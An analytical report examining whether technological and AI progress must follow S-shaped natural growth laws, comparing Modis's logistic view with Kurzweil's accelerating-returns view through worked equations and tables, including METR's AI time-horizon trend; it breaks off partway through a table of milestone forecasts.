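# Is technology an exception to natural growth laws?

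## Growth laws and the argument that technology must obey them

Many things in nature, such as a corn plant or a colony of bacteria in a dish, grow quickly while they are small and then level off. Some writers argue that technology must do the same because technological progress is also a natural growth process. They accuse those who expect otherwise of treating technology as a special case without good reason. Their opponents reply that nature has no such rule, or that the rule does not apply to technology. The dispute matters for any long-range forecast of computing or the economy, and since 2025 much of it has concerned artificial intelligence.

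A chart of AI progress shows how the disagreement starts. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, times professional software engineers on a set of tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that it completes in half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), gives a time horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizons of leading systems had doubled every seven months since 2019, and it read the trend as exponential. It also tried an S-shaped curve, but that curve did not start to bend until far in the future.

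In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. On their fit, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025, so the slowdown had already begun. Their result differs from METR's partly because METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, while they fitted their curve to the time horizon itself, which gives the largest recent values far more weight. They grant that the data alone cannot rule out either reading and call continued exponential growth plausible.

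METR kept adding systems until May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the time horizons of 26 systems and did not challenge the exponential growth, but they describe it as "entirely empirical". METR estimates each system's time horizon without using its release date, so the steady climb comes from the data and not from any assumed law. The data don't show whether the climb will continue, so people who want more than extrapolation look for a general rule about how things grow. Ge and colleagues, for example, argue that technologies tend to improve very fast when they are new, so the recent gains from training AI systems to reason step by step may soon level off.

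### Three growth laws

A growth law is a rule that gives the speed of growth from a quantity's present size and, in some cases, from the room it has left. Write X for the size, t for time and dX/dt for the speed of growth. The simplest law is exponential growth:

dX/dt = rX

Here r is a constant growth rate. A larger quantity grows by more each year, but the percentage increase and the doubling time stay the same. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that grows by 1% a year. The balance doubles in about 70 years, whether it starts at ten dollars or ten million. Felten is sceptical in the essay of the singularity, a predicted period in which technology changes too fast for present expectations to hold.

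Logistic growth adds a brake:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/M)

M is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* traces the equation to 1838, when the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst gave mathematical form to Thomas Malthus's claim that dwindling resources eventually curb a population. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes growth as proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains for it to achieve. Plotted against time, X follows an S-curve. Its inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, is at half the ceiling.

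Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size:

dX/dt = kX²

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the intervals add up to a finite total and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. The famous example is human population. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population to the power 2.01, almost exactly the square in the equation above. Their formula made the population infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they put the date Friday, 13 November in their title. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that world population has not fitted the curve since 1970.

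Sandberg also discusses a formula that joins two of these laws, dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant. Growth is exponential if the exponent φ is 1, but if φ is even slightly greater, X becomes infinite at a finite date. He thinks such an infinity marks the point where some factor missing from the model has to become important, rather than a literal prediction, and that a model can describe the years before that point quite well.

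The table below runs all three laws from a size of 100 and an initial growth rate of 2% a year. The logistic quantity has a ceiling of 1,000. (Its r is 2.22%, because the brake is already taking off a tenth at the start.)

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 148 | 149 | 167 |
| 30 | 178 | 182 | 250 |
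| 40 | 213 | 223 | 500 |
| 49 | 248 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 506 | 739 | infinite at year 50 |
| 200 | 904 | 5,460 | |

For the first ten years, ordinary measurement error could hide the differences. The hyperbolic quantity then pulls away, but the logistic and the exponential stay within 5% of each other until year 40, when the logistic quantity is a fifth of the way to its ceiling. If that ceiling were a million instead of 1,000, the two columns would agree to within 5% for three centuries.

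The best-known exponential in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) put that interval at one year, and in 1975 he lengthened it to two. Moore's law is a trend and not a law of physics. Moore drew his line through five data points, and according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the prediction became self-fulfilling as chip engineers worked to keep up with it.

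### The extension argument

Disputants rarely write out the argument from nature to technology in full. It goes like this:

1. Natural growth processes follow growth law L.
2. Technological change is a natural growth process.
3. Therefore technological change follows L.

This report calls this the extension argument because it extends a law from familiar cases to a new one. L is usually the logistic. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2011) states a very strong form of the first premise, that every exponential describing a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. But the same three-line argument can be made with a different L. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that evolution by its nature accelerates, and that human cultural and technological evolution is a case of it. Modis and Kurzweil are the best-known opponents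 in this dispute, and both argue from nature to technology.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. It is less clear how useful the conclusion is. If L is the logistic, then technology has a ceiling, but the argument doesn't give the ceiling's value, M, or the date of the inflection point. Someone who accepts the logistic law could expect the slowdown next year or in three hundred years.

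An exchange on the forum LessWrong concerned this gap. The post *All exponentials are eventually s curves* criticizes charts that show growth rising forever. It argues that growth always ends, so a model with no end is incomplete, and people who trust it make foolish decisions. One commenter replied that someone calculating a baseball's flight can treat gravity as constant, although it weakens with height, because the ball never gets high enough for the difference to matter. Another pointed out that forecasters who draw an S-curve tend to place the present at the halfway mark. If the present is really at the 1% mark, their curve has the wrong shape in every way that matters. The commenters objected to drawing an end whose date nobody knows, without claiming that growth goes on forever. Their argument is stronger on that narrower point, because a bend in the wrong place is no more accurate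 than a missing one. The post's complaint still holds against a chart that extends growth for decades without a warning.

People often combine the extension argument with a separate argument from physical limits. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, starts from biology, where the growth of bodies and populations wanes. He then considers the objection that innovation keeps postponing the ceiling, and replies that physics sets theoretical limits on computation, so exponential growth in technology must end, and relatively soon. This reply doesn't depend on the biology. It also establishes less than a growth law would, because a limit determines how far growth can go but not whether it slows beforehand. Growth could taper off as it nears the limit or continue at full speed until it gets there.

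Not all of these limits are close. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, so growth that depends on resources must eventually fall below any exponential. He finds a ceiling on knowledge less obvious. Physics limits the information that a region of space can hold, but the limit for a one-kilogram system one metre across is around 10^43 bits.

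### Where an opponent can resist

One objection is that L is the wrong law. Felten maintains that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially, and he counts this against a literal singularity. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment under the essay. He wrote that human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%, and that almost every measure of human output shows the same rise in the growth rate over long periods. Christiano accepts that growth will eventually run into limits, but he argues that the past, taken at face value, does not show a steady exponential now due to flatten, and that growth could reach 10% a year or more before then. Someone who argues this way can accept that technology is a natural process like any other and still reject the forecast of an early slowdown.

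Another opponent accepts the law for rabbits and fruit flies but holds that technology is different. The difference must affect crowding, because crowding is what slows logistic growth. More rabbits in a field, for example, means less grass for each. The fact that chips are made of silicon is therefore irrelevant. Von Foerster and colleagues offered a relevant difference. They argued that creatures that cannot communicate well have to compete, whereas people can form coalitions and face nature together, so additional people may raise the growth rate per head instead of lowering it. Their failed forecast shows that such an advantage may not last, or may not keep producing more people. Sandberg suggests another possible difference, that the growth of knowledge may not depend strongly on resources. But he adds that if the universe holds only a finite stock of useful facts, and each discovery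 makes the next one harder, knowledge could also follow a logistic equation, with the total of what is knowable as its ceiling.

The remaining option is to deny that there is a law at all. On this view, S-shaped growth is common but has different causes in different cases, so one case gives little guidance about the next. Even ecologists use the logistic equation partly for convenience. Von Foerster and colleagues describe the term that slows growth as a popular choice, usually justified on the grounds that populations do not grow without limit and that the curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Many other equations also level off. Technology forecasters use a variety of curves too. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extend past trends and found that growth curves were still popular among several competing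 methods. They add that success depends on picking a suitable curve. Forecasters would have far fewer curves to choose from if one law governed all growth.

### Two senses of "exceptionalism"

Someone who agrees that growth elsewhere in nature is logistic, but expects technology to grow exponentially without end, believes technology is an exception. This is a legitimate objection to the extension argument, because general rules do have exceptions, but the objector then needs to explain why technology is one.

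A critic can also use "exceptionalism" to accuse the other side of special pleading, which means claiming an exemption from a general rule without naming a difference that justifies it. The accusation only makes sense against someone who accepts the rule, because a person who thinks the proposed law is the wrong one, or that no law exists, has not asked for an exemption.

The phrase "technological exceptionalism" has no settled definition in this debate and isn't tied to any particular author. It is mostly a critic's label for the view that technology is exempt from growth laws that hold elsewhere, though most authors who make this charge don't use the term. Modis, for instance, faults Kurzweil and other believers in the singularity for neglecting natural laws, and lists this among the marks of pseudo-science. Vinding is gentler, treating the idea that innovation escapes the general pattern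 as an understandable doubt before arguing against it.

Some sources mention exceptions without criticism. *Growth Models*, part of the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, describes S-curves as the usual path for technological capabilities and compares them to the weight of a growing corn plant. It calls Moore's law "an important exception" so far, meaning only that the trend had not yet begun to flatten.

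## The case that all growth, technology included, follows S-curves

Someone who holds the logistic view strictly would not count Moore's law as an exception, because a trend that has not begun to flatten may still be far below its ceiling. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) allows no exceptions for any kind of natural growth.

One of Modis's examples is a rumour, which spreads slowly when few people know it, because few can pass it on, and again when nearly everyone knows it, because few are left to tell. Diseases spread the same way, from infected people to healthy ones, and he argues that successful products do too, because each buyer brings in others.

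It is less clear what counts as natural growth. In 2006 Modis included even explosions, on the grounds that they have a beginning, a maturity and an end, but in his 2012 chapter he contrasted them with natural growth because they are exponential. If "natural" just means growth that levels off, the law is true by definition and nobody can use it to predict anything. The case for it therefore depends on how many independent examples fit.

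Researchers have fitted S-curves to many kinds of growth. The American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered Verhulst's population equation around 1920 and used it widely, though the population of the United States later exceeded the ceiling they had calculated. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) lists later applications to the growth of single organisms, bacterial cultures and chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied S-curves to technology. He found that hybrid corn seed had replaced traditional seed along similar curves in different American states, though the replacement started a few years apart and took different lengths of time. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield studied 12 industrial innovations and argued that firms adopt an innovation faster when it is more profitable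 and slower when it requires a larger investment.

### How one technology replaces another

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, reduced such cases to one equation. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list the assumptions behind it: many technical advances replace one way of meeting a need with another, the newcomer often takes over completely, and its percentage growth is proportional to the share that the old technology still holds. If f is the newcomer's share of the market, from 0 to 1, then

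df/dt = cf(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1, and c is a constant for each pair of technologies.

Market shares that follow this equation trace an S, and it is hard to judge by eye whether an S has the right shape. Fisher and Pry therefore plotted the logarithm of f/(1 − f), the newcomer's share divided by the old technology's share. Call this ratio the odds. The newcomer's share grows at a percentage rate of c(1 − f), while the old technology's share shrinks at a percentage rate of cf. A ratio grows at the difference between the growth rates of its two parts, which here is c(1 − f) + cf, or simply c. So the odds grow exponentially, at a constant rate, from beginning to end. The logarithm of anything that grows exponentially is a straight line:

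ln(f/(1 − f)) = c(t − h)

Here h is the date at which the two technologies split the market equally.

Suppose a new detergent has 10% of the market this year and 20% four years later. Its odds have gone from 1/9 to 1/4, which means that they have multiplied by 2.25. In the model they go on multiplying by 2.25 every four years:

| Year | Odds | Log of odds | Market share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.11 | −2.20 | 10% |
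| 4 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.56 | −0.58 | 36% |
| 12 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 16 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 74% |
| 20 | 6.41 | 1.86 | 86% |

The share gains 10 points, then 16, 20, 18 and 12, but the log of the odds rises by 0.81 at every step, so two early measurements are enough to calculate the rest.

Fisher and Pry called the time a technology takes to go from a 10% share to a 90% share the takeover time. The odds multiply by 81 over that period, so the takeover time is ln 81, or 4.39, divided by c, which is about 22 years for the detergent. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces their list of 17 substitutions, with takeover times that include 10.5 years for a new type of steel furnace and 58 years for synthetic rubber. When Fisher and Pry measured time in each case in units of its own takeover time, all 17 fell close to a single curve. Rubber strayed furthest,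 because of the effort to promote the synthetic kind during the Second World War. The list was partly forecast, since it puts the halfway point for plastic replacing metal in cars at 1981, ten years after the paper came out.

Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, treated coal, oil and gas as products competing for a market. In Marchetti (1975), *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, he used trends from the 1930s to calculate oil's share of American energy up to 1970, and he came within 1% of the recorded figures. He already had those figures, but the test was still severe, because wars, depressions and wild swings in energy prices could have thrown the results off. None of them had a lasting effect on the curves. Coal strikes did disrupt the trend, but it soon resumed. He concluded that an energy source's whole destiny seemed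 "completely predetermined in the first childhood".

People told Marchetti he should explain the fit before relying on it. He replied that "laws work or don't work", and that the only reason to accept one is that it passes tests. He pointed out that thermodynamics holds for measurements of heat and pressure whether or not anyone can derive it from the motion of molecules. This is the best defense of the logistic law against the complaint that it lacks a mechanism. Marchetti kept testing the law, and by 1979 he and Nakicenovic had tried it on about 300 examples, from the world's energy supply down to electric utilities, and reported a consistently good fit.

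### What the market-share evidence supports

Marchetti had to adjust the model because, with three or more competitors, the shares cannot all follow the two-competitor equation and still add up to 100%. He assigned whatever share the others left to the oldest source that was still growing. In his model, a source therefore rises along one logistic curve and later falls along another, but the peak between them is not logistic. Marchetti and Nakicenovic also warn that new energy sources usually grow faster at first and slow down at around 2 or 3% of the market. They chose the logistic over other S-shaped curves partly because it is easy to interpret and fit. These choices are sensible for summarising data, but they make the comparison with thermodynamics seem too strong.

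Peterka found an economic reason why the equation worked. If each technology's expansion is funded from its own profits, its growth rate is its profit per unit divided by the investment needed to produce one more unit. If two technologies also sell at the same price and need the same investment, the price cancels out, and the difference between their growth rates depends only on the difference in their production costs. As long as the cheaper technology keeps the same cost advantage, the odds grow at a constant rate, as in the Fisher-Pry model. Peterka shows that moderate fluctuations in the cost gap average out, which would explain why the curves are so smooth.

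His derivation also helps to show the limits of the evidence, because the total size of the market plays no part in the result. The new furnaces would replace the old ones along the same curve whether total steel output was doubling every decade or falling. Peterka notes that total production is much less regular than market share because many outside factors affect it.

A market share also has a ceiling of 100% by definition, so we don't need a law of nature to explain why oil's share of a country's energy has a limit. Fisher, Pry and Marchetti found an impressive regularity in how shares approach that ceiling. But the dispute about technology is mostly about whether totals, such as the computing power of a chip or the output of an economy, have a ceiling, and how high it is. A total could keep growing indefinitely even if each new technology replaced the last along an S-curve.

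The model is a simplification even for market shares. Dattee and colleagues accept that the classical models of how products spread fit past data well, but object that these models explain little and leave out changes in price and performance. In their simulation, sales of an old technology drop suddenly when its successor takes off, as they say happened when DVDs replaced video cassettes. The smooth classical curves miss this drop.

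### Modis's knee calculation

Because Modis applies the logistic to totals, he has to estimate the ceiling. He starts from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which describes many technological trends as approaching the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. Modis rightly objects that an exponential has no knee. It grows at a constant percentage rate, and the apparent bend moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. A logistic curve, however, visibly departs from the exponential it first follows, and Modis takes the point where this happens as the latest at which a knee could occur.

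The odds from the Fisher-Pry model give the size of the gap. Let p be the fraction of the ceiling M that a process has reached, so that its size is Mp. The odds p/(1 − p) grow exponentially forever, and while p is tiny they are almost equal to p. The exponential on which the logistic starts out is therefore Mp/(1 − p). Dividing this by Mp gives 1/(1 − p), and subtracting 1 gives the amount by which the exponential exceeds the logistic, as a share of the logistic's current value:

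gap = 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p)

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential exceeds logistic by | Ceiling as a multiple of present size |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis thinks most people would agree that a 15% gap is too large to miss. It occurs at 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for growth by a factor of 7.7, rounded by Modis to seven. The inflection point is then less than three of the original doubling times away, or between five and six years if the quantity had been doubling every two years.

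His text mistakenly describes the gap as a fraction of the final ceiling, but his figures are fractions of the curve's current value, as in the derivation above. When the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the gap is only about 2% of the ceiling. This mistake doesn't change his sevenfold result.

If a trend still looks exponential, it has probably not passed 13% of its ceiling, so at least a sevenfold rise remains. This calculation sets no maximum, because a process at 1% of its ceiling, or at a millionth, also looks exponential. Modis needs a maximum to rule out a singularity, and he derives one from what he calls infant mortality. A rabbit or a careless foot can kill a tree seedling shorter than a tenth of its final height. Similarly, he argues, a process that has achieved less than 10% of its potential growth cannot have a serious impact on society. Since people already notice the impact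 of the trends in question, he concludes that those trends must have reached 10% and that at most a tenfold rise remains.

This step is not justified. A thing's impact depends on its size relative to its surroundings, not relative to its final size. A giant sequoia at a tenth of its final height is as tall as a house and too big for a rabbit to threaten. Modis partly recognizes this problem. He remarks that a seedling a few centimetres high may seem unimaginably large to a cell in its root, but dismisses this as a distorted point of view that believers in the singularity may share. Yet anyone watching a trend from inside it is in the cell's position, because they can measure the trend's present size but don't know its final size.

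Modis also offers three real cases in which, he says, the knee came at about the right place. His figures for them changed between 2006 and 2012:

| Case | Share of ceiling at the knee, 2006 | Share of ceiling at the knee, 2012 |
|---|---:|---:|
| US oil production | 10% | 7% |
| Moore's law | 3% | 12.5% |
| World population | 8% or 28% | 8% |

The most telling change is in the figure for Moore's law. Both times, Modis placed the knee at the date of writing and counted the doublings he expected to remain. In 2006 he expected five, which would multiply the number of transistors by at most 32 and so put the present at about 3% of the ceiling. In 2012 he expected three, which gave 12.5%. Because he assumed each time that the knee was in the present, these figures can't show how far along a curve people begin to notice a trend. For population, the 28% came from dating the explosion to 1950, and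 he dropped that date in the later version. The narrower range of 2012 therefore comes more from his choices than from new evidence.

Population causes a further problem. Modis's fit to twentieth-century data levels off at around 9 billion people. When he fits a logistic to data going back to the time of Christ, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. (He says humanity has covered 23% of this second curve, but 6 billion people are only about a third of 1% of 1.75 trillion.) The 2.5 billion people alive in 1950 were 28% of the lower ceiling and 0.14% of the higher one. Modis thinks forecasts for 2700 belong in fiction, but he argues the higher figure may be possible. If that is the real ceiling, people noticed the population explosion long before it reached 10% of it.

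Much depends on that 10%. In the 2006 review, Modis used his knee figures to cap the ultimate power of computers at about 10^25 operations a second, whereas Kurzweil forecast 10^50 and beyond. The logistic equation gives no reason to prefer either number. In 2012 Modis added a different reason for the lower figure, that people will stop wanting more computing power, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. That could be true, but it is a claim about demand that needs evidence about computing.

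He has firmer statistical evidence for the American economy. A logistic curve fitted the growth of US GDP about three times better than an exponential on his measure of error. Part of that advantage is automatic, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential. Still, a margin this wide suggests that percentage growth had slowed. But growth can slow for decades without approaching a ceiling, and a comparison between two curves leaves out the other shapes slowing growth could take.

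### S-curves inside larger S-curves

Modis describes long-lasting growth as a chain of S-shaped steps, each beginning with some fundamental change such as a mutation or a major innovation. A new technology may therefore start a new S-curve, whatever the ceiling of the previous one. But he argues that the envelope curve, the overall curve that the steps trace, is also a logistic with its own ceiling. His two examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves.

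In his construction the steps are small and short at the start of the envelope, largest and longest around its middle, and small and short again towards its end. The length of a product's life cycle therefore indicates a position on the envelope. Some of the values from his table are:

| Life cycle compared with the longest | Envelope completed, if before the middle | Envelope completed, if after the middle |
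|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 95% |

Modis imagines a labourer who loads boxes for a computer manufacturer and notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to. The labourer could conclude that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis applied the same reasoning to Microsoft Windows. Vista had lasted 57% as long as Windows XP, the longest-lived version, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long as XP. From these figures, he estimated that Windows had reached between 69% and 80% of its potential and would end by the late 2020s.

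But we would also expect shorter life cycles if technology were accelerating. To distinguish acceleration from slowing growth, we would have to measure how much better each new computer is than the last. In Modis's pattern, the improvements shrink along with the life cycles, whereas in an accelerating industry they need not. His Windows calculation uses only the time between releases, so he assumes the envelope S-curve that the calculation was supposed to reveal.

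Modis adds that chains of S-curves include long lulls, when one step has ended and the next has barely begun. He expected a lull of about 20 years for microchips and operating systems, and thought such pauses would give society time to adapt. However, a lull occurs only if the new technology starts after the old one has stopped improving. If it starts earlier, the curves overlap and the total can keep climbing.

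Modis's two examples of a completed envelope don't settle the matter either. The number of stable elements is finite and Italy has room for only so much useful railway, so both had to level off. They provide little evidence about a process whose final total is in dispute. Nesting S-curves inside larger ones also makes the law very hard to refute. A trend that flattens fits the law, one that has not flattened is at an early stage, and one that flattens and then takes off again has started the next step of a larger curve. Only a forecast that names a ceiling or a date in advance can be wrong. Modis does make such forecasts, but a miss would refute only the forecast, since he could always blame it on the wrong choice of curve.

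### Society as the brake

Physical limits could stop a trend, but Modis argues that society also restrains runaway trends, mostly without anyone intending it. His main example is deaths from car accidents in the United States. The annual rate rose until the mid-1920s and then stayed near 24 deaths per 100,000 people for some sixty years, even though the number of cars, their design, the speed limits and the law all changed. He suggests that Americans tolerate roughly this level of danger, protesting when deaths rise above it and relaxing the rules when they fall below it. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in the 1960s, around the time of a peak in the death rate, and Modis believes that somebody else would have raised the alarm if Nader had not.

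The steady line depends on counting deaths per inhabitant. Modis reasonably prefers this measure because it reflects the pain society feels. But if deaths per inhabitant stayed level while cars became more common, a chart of deaths per car would show decades of improvement with no fixed level. The rate per inhabitant also fell after 1980, which Modis attributes to people travelling by air instead. If Americans adjusted their behaviour to keep the rate near 24, one would expect them to have driven more recklessly until it came back up.

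His second case is AIDS, where his forecast was successful. Modis fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of the species. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the figures for the following years stayed close to it until new drugs brought deaths down after 1995. He credits a "subconscious collective concern" with holding the disease back before those drugs existed. The fit shows that deaths levelled off but not why, and other explanations match the data just as well. An epidemic slows when it runs short of people who are easily infected, which is the same mechanism as in his own example of the rumour. Deliberate campaigns to change sexual behaviour could also have made deaths level off.

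Modis extends the idea to nuclear power, whose share of the energy market grew unusually fast in the 1970s before opposition slowed it, and to world population, where he says rising living standards gave people things they preferred to having more children. He picked all four of his cases knowing that the trend had slowed. To establish a general brake, he would also have to look for trends that nobody restrained, and he reports no such search. It also matters whether people wanted the growth. Most people wanted fewer deaths from cars and AIDS, and many wanted less nuclear power, whereas chip engineers worked for decades to keep Moore's law going and their customers paid them to do it.

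## The case that acceleration is the natural law

Engineers kept Moore's law going partly by designing new chips on computers that ran on older ones. Ray Kurzweil thinks this kind of feedback drives all evolution, and he has based a rival growth law on it. He argues in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to build the next, so each stage takes less time than the one before.

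Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution at a faster pace, because in both, each advance helps produce the next. DNA gave living things a way to record successful designs that evolution could build on. Once the basic animal body plans existed, evolution could work on organs such as the brain. Humans then made tools and used them to make better tools. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but they now use computers to work out many details of new ones.

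He adds a second feedback. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money into it, which raises its growth rate. By his figures, the amount of computation a dollar buys took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year when he wrote. He also estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, hence his claim that the twenty-first century will bring about a thousand times as much technological change as the twentieth.

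This argument has the same form as the extension argument but applies a different law. Evolutionary processes accelerate, technological change is an evolutionary process, and therefore technological change accelerates. Anyone who accepts the premises but expects technology to stall is now the one treating technology as an exception.

Kurzweil accepts that rabbits and bacteria follow S-curves, which he says are typical when a system of roughly fixed complexity, such as a species, multiplies in a niche with finite resources. A growing rabbit population still consists of the same kind of rabbit, whereas evolution changes the design, and a better design can open a new niche. So Modis compares technology to a growing population, while Kurzweil compares it to the history of life. We can't determine from biology alone which comparison fits chip speed.

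One weakness of Kurzweil's first premise is that it relies on a single line of descent, from the first cells to humans and their machines. Bacteria have been evolving for just as long without building machines. Tracing evolution back from humans selects the one branch that produced a technological species, and that branch may have accelerated even if evolution in general does not.

### Kurzweil's reply to Modis

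Kurzweil replied to Modis's 2012 chapter in a comment printed with it. He mainly objects that Modis attacks a claim he never made, that every exponential goes on forever. He says the law of accelerating returns covers only basic measures of the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. He agrees that each paradigm, meaning one technical approach to a task, has its own limits and follows an S-curve, but he argues that these measures grow exponentially because they span many paradigms.

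Kurzweil argues that Moore's law can end without ending the growth of computing, because research money goes into possible successors as an old approach matures. In the 1950s, for instance, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. By then transistors had found a market in portable radios, and they took over in computers too. Integrated circuits came next. Kurzweil counts five paradigms of computing and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

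He considers Modis's data on GDP, population, car accidents, AIDS cases and nuclear power irrelevant because they "are not information technologies". He also rejects the number of Internet users, because the number of people doing anything will obviously level off. He would count bits, or bits per dollar, instead. He objects that the number of transistors on a chip belongs to a single paradigm. He wants to use calculations per second per constant dollar, which he said had grown faster than exponentially for more than a century.

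Modis had also written that believers in the singularity measure intelligence by speed of calculation. In response, Kurzweil points to his own long discussion of software and cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a further factor of 43,000.

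Kurzweil's reply rebuts part of Modis's case. A plateau in car deaths is evidence about the price of computation only if one law governs both, which is the point in dispute. But Kurzweil is also claiming an exemption when he sets information technologies apart, and he needs a reason for it. The obvious reason is that computers, unlike cars, help to design their successors, and this feedback affects the speed of growth. He would still have to show that the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of each further improvement, and in the reply he relies mostly on the record so far.

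Kurzweil has not kept to this boundary himself. Modis charted US GDP in response to a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, where Kurzweil presented GDP as exponential. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) illustrated explosive growth with the number of nodes on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, which is a count of connected machines and does not measure bits per dollar.

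The narrower law, which covers only information technologies, also has less support from nature because it rests mainly on a century of computing. The broader law covers all evolutionary processes, so it can draw on billions of years of life. Kurzweil uses the broader law to argue that acceleration is natural, but uses the narrower one when Modis produces a counterexample.

### How much room is left

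Modis and Kurzweil both accept that a chain of S-curves can carry growth past the limits of any one technology. Modis holds that the chain forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling, and he complained that Kurzweil seemed unaware of this. Kurzweil called the point irrelevant because successive paradigms had kept computing on a smooth exponential for a long time. But computing would have the same record if it were still early in a very large S-curve, so that record can't rule out a ceiling.

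Kurzweil concedes that there is a physical limit, because calculating, storing or transmitting a bit takes some matter and energy. In 2012 he estimated that the price-performance of computing could still improve trillions-fold before reaching it, about as much as it had improved since the first computers. A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings, which at one a year would last until about 2052, a few years after 2045, the date his book gives for the singularity. He and Modis therefore disagree about how high the limit is, since Modis's three worked examples allowed at most a 14-fold rise, or fewer than four doublings.

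Kurzweil had already accepted a further condition in 2006, when he wrote that anyone extending an exponential has to make sure that the paradigms to support it are available and will not saturate. The condition is sensible, but it makes his forecast depend on particular technologies. If the next paradigm fails, growth could stall with most of the trillionfold room unused.

The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who also commented on Modis's chapter, cared less about ceilings. He defined the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology. The critical question is how much computation and software that requires, and whether progress will reach that level. Growth along an S-curve could reach it before leveling off, so Modis's law would rule out Vinge's singularity only if the curve's ceiling were too low.

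### The milestones data

Modis and Kurzweil have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. For an article published in 2002, Modis collected 302 turning points in the history of the universe, and Kurzweil charted them in his book as evidence of acceleration. The events came from 15 timelines, of which Modis considers 12 independent, though elsewhere in the same chapter he says 13. He acknowledges that he supplied the dates for one timeline, which had none, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

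He sorted the events by age into time buckets that widen towards the past, and treated each cluster of events as one milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which together count as the last one.

To get a quantity out of the dates, Modis defined

importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone

He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. If I is their common importance and g is the gap before the next milestone, then

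change = I/g

Modis calculated change only from the gap between milestones, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap counts as twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap. He did not measure how much agriculture or the transistor altered anything, so the only evidence for acceleration is that the milestones get closer together.

He fitted two curves to the change per milestone. On the exponential, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. The logistic version is a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of an S-curve. It climbs in the same way at first, but it peaks in the mid-1990s and then falls. In his units, change is simply 1 divided by the gap in years, which makes it easy to add the gaps to his forecasts:

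| Milestone | Exponential: change | Year | Gap to next (years) | Logistic: change | Year | Gap to next (years) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 29 | 0.154 | 2009 | 6.5 | 0.0223 | 2033 | 45 |
| 30 | 0.325 | 2015 | 3.1 | 0.0146 | 2078 | 68 |
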